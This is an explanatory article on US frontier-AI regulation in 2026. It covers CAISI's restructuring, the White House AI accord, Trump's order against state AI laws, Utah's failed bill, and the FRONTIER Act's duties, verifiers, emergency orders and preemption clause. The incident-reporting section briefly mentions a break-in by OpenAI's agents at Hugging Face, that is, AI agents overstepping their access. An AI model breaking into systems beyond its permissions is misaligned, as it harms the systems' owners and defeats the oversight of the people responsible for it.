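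The Atlantic Council wants Congress to provide some of these protections. Under its proposal, the government would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and would have to send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit wouldn't have helped Anthropic, whose public model was back after 19 days, but officials might have struggled to write the required finding.

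The Atlantic Council also proposes that CAISI carry out the safety reviews and that BIS restrict a model only after CAISI makes a written finding against it. It warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to a ban, so the threshold for a review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. This is a strong argument for requiring at least a basic report.

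### The testers move closer to the White House

CAISI was poorly prepared for a bigger role. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and less than a tenth of the chip cost of one training run of 10^26 operations. It had stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published in La Nación.

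By October the body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters think it could bring the testers more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff could soften the testers' findings, and with no published reports, outsiders could not tell if that happened.

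At the end of September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside auditor and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding", which means a company can break them without a legal penalty.

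The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that date each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. None of these commitments requires a company to share the auditor's findings with the government or the public.

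## Federal attempts to override or replace the state laws

Before any state had a reporting law for frontier AI, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI laws for ten years through the 2025 budget package, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban. A second attempt to block state AI laws, in the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

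### Executive Order 14365

Trump then tried to override the state laws without Congress. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, normally needs a statute or a rule based on one, and a president can't cancel a state law by signing an order. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, therefore relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies.

The order required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme that was not spent on building networks. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the condition, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With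 Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The order told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. No such standard is publicly known as of 6 December 2026. Such a standard would probably have a weak legal basis, because Congress gave the commission power over communications, and training a model isn't communication.

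On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

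The lawsuits had their most visible effect in Colorado. The Justice Department and xAI sued over the state's AI Act, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement. The lawsuits may have contributed to that change, but Colorado's act wasn't a frontier reporting law. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois enacted a stricter law the following July.

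### The letter to Utah

The White House had more success with a private letter to Utah's Republican legislature. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google employee, had proposed HB 286, which resembled California's SB 53 and used the same 10^26 threshold. Its main duties fell on companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, which would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots. Employees who reported dangers could have sued over retaliation.

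On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Every member who voted in a House committee supported the bill, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The word "unfixable" suggests that officials objected to any state law of this kind rather than to particular clauses. Such a letter influences legislators in the president's party but has very little effect on the California and New York state governments. It didn't hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

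On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework that had no legal force. EPIC called the framework "light on protection". The trade group CCIA welcomed it, although its president, Matt Schruers, warned that an overly restrictive approach might bring legal challenges, Broadband Breakfast reported.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

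Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had challenged Biden's reporting duty, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bill on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. It would also have set safety rules for frontier developers and funded AI education, research and workforce programmes.

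Labour unions and consumer groups objected at once. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called tying the hands of states "not acceptable", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who warned in a letter that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court. The worry was reasonable, because a rule about how a chatbot treats children can force a company to change how it trains the model, and the company could then claim that the rule regulates development.

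As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The Act's rules differ a good deal from those in the draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026; Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*).

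| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Incident notice | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Who licenses outside verifiers | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Emergency orders | None | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
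| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws overridden | Those aimed at developing AI models, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |

### Which developers the bill covers

The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws and, like California's law, counts operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

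The bill tells the under secretary to set the threshold where it will cover the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. The bill would already miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends.

Above the threshold, the duties increase with a developer's size. The figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

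| Tier | Financial test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Public report with each new model; incident notices |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Public risk framework; yearly outside audit; registration; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

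The FRONTIER Act's spending test partly closes a gap in the state laws. A start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $3 billion on AI over three years would be a large developer under the Act, but its revenue would be too low for the main duties in California, New York or Illinois to apply.

### Frameworks, incident reports and verifiers

Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, as in California. But the under secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company couldn't comply by promising very little. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

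The incident rules would fix the largest weakness of the state laws. The bill counts unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control over a model as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. A developer that discovered a theft of weights on 1 March would have to tell the under secretary by 4 March. Developers would also have to report a break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face if the model was above the threshold. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers that broke the rules.

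The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the under secretary. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and report to the government and the company at least every six months. Unlike an ordinary auditor, who checks whether a company followed its own framework, it would also have to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

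The standard for that judgement is vague. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its size and probability. If a company expected a model to add $100 billion to the economy, and a verifier saw a 1% chance that it would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 million, a thousandth of the benefit, and the model would pass. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were 50%. The verifier would depend on forecasts of benefits that companies have an incentive to exaggerate, and there is no accepted way to estimate the risk either.

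Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This would help attract firms to a new and risky business. The main penalty for careless work would be the loss of a licence, which the under secretary would have to revoke if a verifier had missed inadequate protections in a model it verified.

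### Emergency orders

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No American reporting rule had included a power to stop training. A provisional order could last 45 days. The secretary would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new evidence. Congress would receive each order within three days.

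These procedures respond fairly directly to the export-control order that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June, but they might not have shortened that shutdown. If a company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and make a decision, whereas Anthropic's public model was back after 19 days. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could get around that by giving another reason. In June, for example, officials were reportedly worried about foreign military intelligence, which they might have argued was a separate reason from catastrophic risk.

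### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't target developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

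As introduced, the bill sets a ceiling, so no state may demand more than federal law does in these areas. A floor would let states demand more but not less. For example, a company that trained a model above 10^26 operations, earns $600 million a year and spends $250 million a year on AI is a large developer in Illinois. From 2028, Illinois requires it to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. Federal law would require neither, because the company's AI spending over three years is $750 million, below the bill's $1 billion threshold. Illinois would have to drop both duties for this company under a ceiling but could keep them under a floor.

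The ceiling in Section 9 of the July text has no start date of its own, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. For much of that year, no American government could enforce a developer's framework. The clause on incident reports also covers incidents involving any "AI model", not only models above the threshold. A state apparently couldn't require a company to report the theft of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and federal law wouldn't require it either.

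On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

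Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective, which won't always be obvious. For example, a state might require companies to report stolen model weights within 24 hours, but only if the theft injured someone. That deadline is stricter than the July bill's 72 hours, but the duty covers far fewer thefts. Comparing the laws clause by clause would let the state keep its faster deadline without excusing companies from the broader federal duty.

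### The case for one standard and the case for the states

Supporters of a national standard say that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. At a panel on 1 December, Schruers argued that inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA also estimates that preemption would be worth $600 billion to the federal budget.

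The patchwork argument is weak for frontier reporting because the three state laws are very similar and mostly don't apply to small companies. Schruers's example was conflicting rules on checking users' ages, which is a real problem but is unrelated to safety tests.

A better argument for federal rules is that a federal official can compare incident reports with intelligence about foreign hackers and act across the whole country, while California's reports go to a state emergency office. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This supports a federal duty to report, but states could still keep theirs.

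The states' strongest argument is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. Fiefia told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", referring to the June draft's time limit. The July bill's ban on state rules has no time limit. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, leaving courts to settle direct conflicts between state and federal law.

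States also provide some protection if the federal government loses interest in enforcement. The July bill would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, but they couldn't start a case while the US attorney general was pursuing the same company for the same violation, and any case they had already started would be put on hold. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and let it drag on. If the federal rules were only a minimum, a state could still enforce its own stricter law.

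The July bill also offers employees less than some of the state laws do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had opposed the June draft, considered it an improvement but complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, but no committee vote on the bill is publicly known as of 6 December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and the sponsors will have to reintroduce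 it.

Republicans will lose their majority in the next Congress. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House. Trahan may go ahead with the bill without Obernolte, its main Republican sponsor, who had not agreed to her changes.

Democrats have enough votes in the House to pass a federal minimum standard that states could exceed, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so they would need at least four Republicans there. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. His administration called a Republican's modest reporting bill in Utah unfixable, and signing the federal bill would mean letting states go further than the Utah bill would have.
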